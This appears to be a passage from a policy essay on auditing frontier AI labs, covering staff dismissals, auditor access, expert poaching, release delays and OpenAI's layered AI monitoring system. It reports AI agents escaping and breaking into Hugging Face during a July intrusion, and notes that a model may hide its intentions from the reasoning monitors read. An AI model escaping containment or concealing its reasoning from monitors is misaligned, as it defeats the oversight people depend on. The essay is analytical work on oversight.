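In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation helping to analyse OpenAI's models. According to Zvi,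 all three had been closely involved with the outside report on the July intrusion.

Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. Removal protection wouldn't have settled that either, since breaking a confidentiality rule could well be good cause for dismissal. But if the protection had covered these researchers, the board would have had a say in the decision. Labs could also help by writing down in advance what staff may tell an outside auditor. Otherwise, an audit could put the insiders most willing to help it at greater risk.

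Protected officials can be slow, mistaken or obstructive, and a company could find it hard to remove them. Caputo accepts that the proposal would cause friction, but thinks this is justified because a lab's commercial aims can diverge from the public good. He still wants outside regulation. A board could limit the damage from a bad appointment by giving safety officers fixed terms.

### Auditors who know less than the lab

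Older industries give some idea of how audit might affect labs, but several features of labs could strengthen or weaken the effect. The first is how little an outsider knows. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the July intrusion had two days at OpenAI, and later four more. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

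If an auditor is unlikely to find a fault, managers have little reason to find it first. An auditor who looks at the wrong time is even less likely to find it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the July intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

An auditor who can't judge a model may examine the lab's controls instead, and the lab then needs people to run and document them. So a large gap in knowledge between the auditor and the lab may well increase the number of internal monitors, but it also lets the lab more easily satisfy the auditor with monitors who do very little. More access would help auditors judge models and notice when monitors do little.

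### Competition for the same experts

Labs often want to hire the people who can audit a frontier model. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

If an audit rule makes every lab hire more safety staff, some of that staff will come from the auditors. Internal oversight would grow while outside audit got worse, and labs would have less reason to fear that auditors would find a fault the lab had missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors. These would reduce conflicts of interest, but in a field with so few experts they might leave auditors short of staff.

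Movement between the two sides can also do some good. Paul Christiano helped develop a central method for training chatbots at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a research group that studied whether AI systems were dangerous, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who has worked on both sides is harder to mislead. Audit could also increase the supply of experts over a few years by giving more people a reason to train, but not in time for the audits due in the next few months.

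### Models that change between audits

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would examine roughly one model in three while it was still new. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A lab can also answer a critical report by saying, perhaps truthfully, that it has already replaced the model.

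This makes permanent internal monitors more valuable, so a sensible auditor would press for them. She might examine the lab's monitoring in depth once a year and return after a serious incident or a big release. According to Gomez and colleagues, findings about a model go out of date fastest and findings about governance last longest, so an auditor who wants her work to last will focus more on how the lab checks itself.

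Governance is also the easiest thing for a lab to document without changing anything. A rule that the board must hear about every serious incident might stay in force for years while the lab quietly narrows what counts as serious. Auditors would need to look at real incidents each time, even if the rule hadn't changed.

### Revenue lost to delay

Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion a year. If a safety team delays its release by two weeks and the lab loses those sales, the delay costs about $190 million, or 190 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. A manager who compares the two amounts will not want to find many problems just before a release.

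But OpenAI did pause training, and it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without a law requiring it to. After a public disaster, a lab may expect another one to do it more harm than waiting would, though it is unclear how long that view lasts.

Audit could also make delay less damaging to a lab. Much of a lab's fear about delaying is that it will lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, which was part of Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise. If an auditor holds every lab to the same standard, each loses less by waiting. This is a reason to prefer compulsory audits to voluntary ones, although compulsion helps less if important competitors are in countries where the rule doesn't apply.

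### Monitoring by AI systems

OpenAI has already automated much of its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a layered system. Probes look for suspicious patterns inside a model, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full record if something seems wrong. The system then alerts a person.

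When OpenAI replayed the July intrusion, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the engineers knew about the intrusion when they built the system, so this was an easier test than a new intrusion would be. A case from September is better evidence. A model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later.

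If monitoring costs little, a lab should do more of it, with or without an auditor. The low cost also makes the original claim harder to test, because a lab might greatly increase its oversight without hiring anybody. Researchers who counted only staff would miss this increase. They could also measure what share of the lab's work the monitoring system covers, how many alerts a person investigates, and whether anyone stops a training run as a result.

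AI monitors have weaknesses that human ones don't. A model may learn to leave its intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read, and a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches if the same lab trained both. If labs automate much of their research, as OpenAI expects, AI systems could do most of the work and most of the checking.

On the other hand, an outsider can test an AI monitor much more thoroughly than a human one. She could run a thousand planted faults through it in an afternoon, while no internal audit department would tolerate that much testing. The monitor also records everything it flags. An auditor who can read those records can more easily show that the lab ignored a warning, which gives the lab a reason to act on warnings. But it also gives the lab a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, so an auditor should check whether anyone has changed the monitor's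 settings.
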